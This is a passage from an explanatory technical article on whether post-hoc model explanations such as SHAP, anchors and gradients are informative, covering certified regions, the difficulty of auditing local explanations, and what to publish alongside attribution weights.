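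SHAP uses outputs from much more of the input space, but it is still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth when removed features take values from the whole dataset. Its values at $x_0$ then depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. These trees can fit any random labels in leaves too small to contain such inputs or to affect the average much. SHAP is uninformative even for sums of deep single-feature trees, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative if $n$ is large enough.

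The title of the paper's latest version, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, is stronger than the results. The first version already proves an exception for anchors, which are rules such as "income above \$50,000 and no bankruptcies". An anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if every input that satisfies the rule gets the same decision.

An anchor that holds for 99% of such inputs is uninformative for those trees, however, because a tree could fit the random labels inside the remaining 1%. "Uninformative" here means that the reader can't rule out a model that fails at exactly the inputs that matter. Most applicants would still find it useful to know that 99% of people in their range are approved.

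But the definition is lenient in that any reduction in complexity counts, however small, even if it does not help answer the reader's question. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work, and they also leave open how simple a model must be in practice. For example, accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, but the class of low-curvature functions is still quite complex.

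### Certifying a region

The provider of an explanation often knows more about the model than the reader does, and can publish some of that knowledge. Günther and colleagues propose supplementing a gradient with a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$, such that the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance within distance $r$ of the input. With these two numbers added, gradients are informative for all differentiable models with bounded slopes.

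For the running example, the provider could publish the gradient (12, 4) with a radius of 0.1 and a rate of 8.3. The earlier bound for tangents, which is $\delta r^2/2$ here, limits the error to at most about 0.042 anywhere within the radius. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the tangent predicts an increase of 1.2, and the actual increase is 1.23.

A provider can also certify the surrogate's error directly. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) looks for a box around the input in which the surrogate and the model differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the tangent at (2, 3) holds in a box that extends 0.26 each way along both axes. It also holds in a box that extends only 0.1 each way along $x_1$ but 1.1 along $x_2$, since the model is linear in $x_2$.

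The shape of the box can show that a weight is misleading. At (0, 3), the gradient of $x_1^2x_2$ is (0, 0), which suggests that neither feature matters. With the same tolerance, the surrogate holds for any value of $x_2$ if $x_1$ stays at 0, but if $x_2$ stays at 3, it holds only for changes of up to 0.41 in $x_1$. The reader can see from this limit that $x_1$ matters a short distance away.

Someone who can only query the model can't be certain that the surrogate is within tolerance everywhere in a box, since the model's output might have a narrow spike between the queries. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) therefore certifies boxes with high probability, which approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. A held-out sample gives a weaker guarantee. If the surrogate is within tolerance on 1,000 fresh perturbations, one can be 95% confident that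 it is outside tolerance on less than 0.3% of the neighborhood.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want providers to turn certificates into plain statements for people who don't know what a gradient is. In their example, a 32-year-old is refused a loan and told to raise her account balance from \$4,000 to \$14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the advice will still apply when she is 34, or whether saving even more could hurt.

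Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, contains advice for an applicant without savings, which is to save 100 marks. The advice also holds for any larger amount, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, while a new job or more dependents might change the result. For SHAP, the card includes several explanations to show how stable the values are. It also includes information on whether the values are connected to the prediction, which is possible only if the features don't interact strongly.

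### What an outside auditor can check

These certificates help only if the reader trusts the provider. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who doesn't. The provider gives the auditor a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. Each explanation is a region around the case and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor can't choose inputs to run through the model.

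The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad. An explanation is bad if its simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a fraction γ of the data in its region. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside its region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the data, only about $n\lambda$ of $n$ sampled cases will fall in it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, whatever method the auditor uses. They also give a procedure that succeeds with roughly

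$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\epsilon_1$ is the permitted relative error in the threshold γ, and $\epsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations. With γ and $\epsilon_1$ both at 0.1 and a λ of 1%, the second term is already a million.

Regions contain very little data when there are many features. Suppose an applicant is average on ten independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, and the region extends half a standard deviation either side of the average on every feature. The region then contains about one applicant in 15,000, or about one in 200 million if there are 20 features.

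A larger region would contain more data, but a linear surrogate may not fit the model there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. For a point on the outer sphere, either a linear explanation over a ball is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, that is at most one data point in 19,683.

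The explanation can also change with the size of the region. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points and fitted linear classifiers inside circles of different sizes around one point. One feature's coefficient was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones, so an auditor who doesn't know the radius can't tell which sign to expect. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of radii, and prefer the larger region if two surrogates are equally simple and accurate.

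The bounds don't cover SHAP, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no clear region or local classifier for it. In the local-fit view, the region is the set of masked inputs, and the local classifier is a surrogate that is linear in the mask. But this doesn't make SHAP any easier to audit from real cases, because hardly any real applicant matches another on half the features and has zeros for the rest. The sample would contain almost nothing to check the surrogate against.

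An earlier approach avoids regions by checking whether cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) estimate how many cases this takes. This check suits explanations that many cases share, such as rules, but not lists of real-valued weights, which are rarely identical for two cases.

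The difficulty largely disappears if the auditor can query the model. About 740 perturbations drawn from the published neighborhood are enough to estimate how often a surrogate disagrees with the model, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on λ or on the number of features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also conclude that auditors need more access to the model. The auditor would still have to check that the company uses the same model for the audit as for its customers and doesn't treat artificial inputs differently.

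### What to publish with the weights

How much a reader can conclude about the running example depends on what comes with the attribution:

| Published for the input (2, 3) | What follows |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP values (6, 6), the prediction and the baseline output | The outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 3) are equal |
| The same, plus a typical error of 6 on masks that keep one feature | Those two outputs are both 0 or both 12 |
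| C-LIME weights (12, 4.01), a noise width of 0.1 and a typical error of 0.06 | The surrogate is within 0.3 of the model on at least 96% of perturbations |
| The gradient (12, 4), a radius of 0.1 and a rate of 8.3 | The tangent is within 0.042 of the model everywhere inside the radius |

For KernelSHAP, the error rules out $3x_1 + 2x_2$, which the surrogate would fit perfectly. But the size of the error doesn't distinguish a model that needs both features to output 12 from one that needs only either feature. Publishing the errors with their signs would distinguish them, because the surrogate is too high if the model needs both features and too low if either one is enough.

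But no error measured on masks can distinguish $x_1^2x_2$ from $6x_1x_2 - 2x_1^2x_2$, because their outputs agree at every corner even though their slopes along $x_1$ are 12 and −6. For questions about small changes, the impossibility theorem therefore applies to KernelSHAP even when the provider publishes the neighborhood and the held-out error. Answering those questions requires fitting the explanation on a different neighborhood.

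A published error is more informative for Integrated Gradients, because its loss compares slopes. In the one-feature example, where both models had an attribution of 12, the gradient-matching loss is 0 for $6x$ and 576 for the model that rises and then falls. A loss of zero would establish that a smooth model has a slope of 6 at the input, but a small loss would not. If the slope is about 6.1 for most of the line and −6 for the last hundredth, the attribution is still 12 and the loss is only about 5.8.

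For C-LIME and SmoothGrad, reporting the neighborhood and the held-out error resolves most of the practical objection. The weights describe average slopes over a stated range, and the error measures how far the surrogate usually is from the model. The weights and the error don't satisfy Günther and colleagues' definition for arbitrarily complex models, because the points where the surrogate is far off could be anywhere. A reader who needs a guarantee for one particular change should ask for a certified region or for the model's output after that change.

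A reader can't conclude from any of this what will happen outside the model. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects. If a model's score rises with income when the other inputs are held fixed, raising only the income entry will raise the score. But an applicant who takes a new job to earn more also changes the entry for time with their current employer, and the score may fall.
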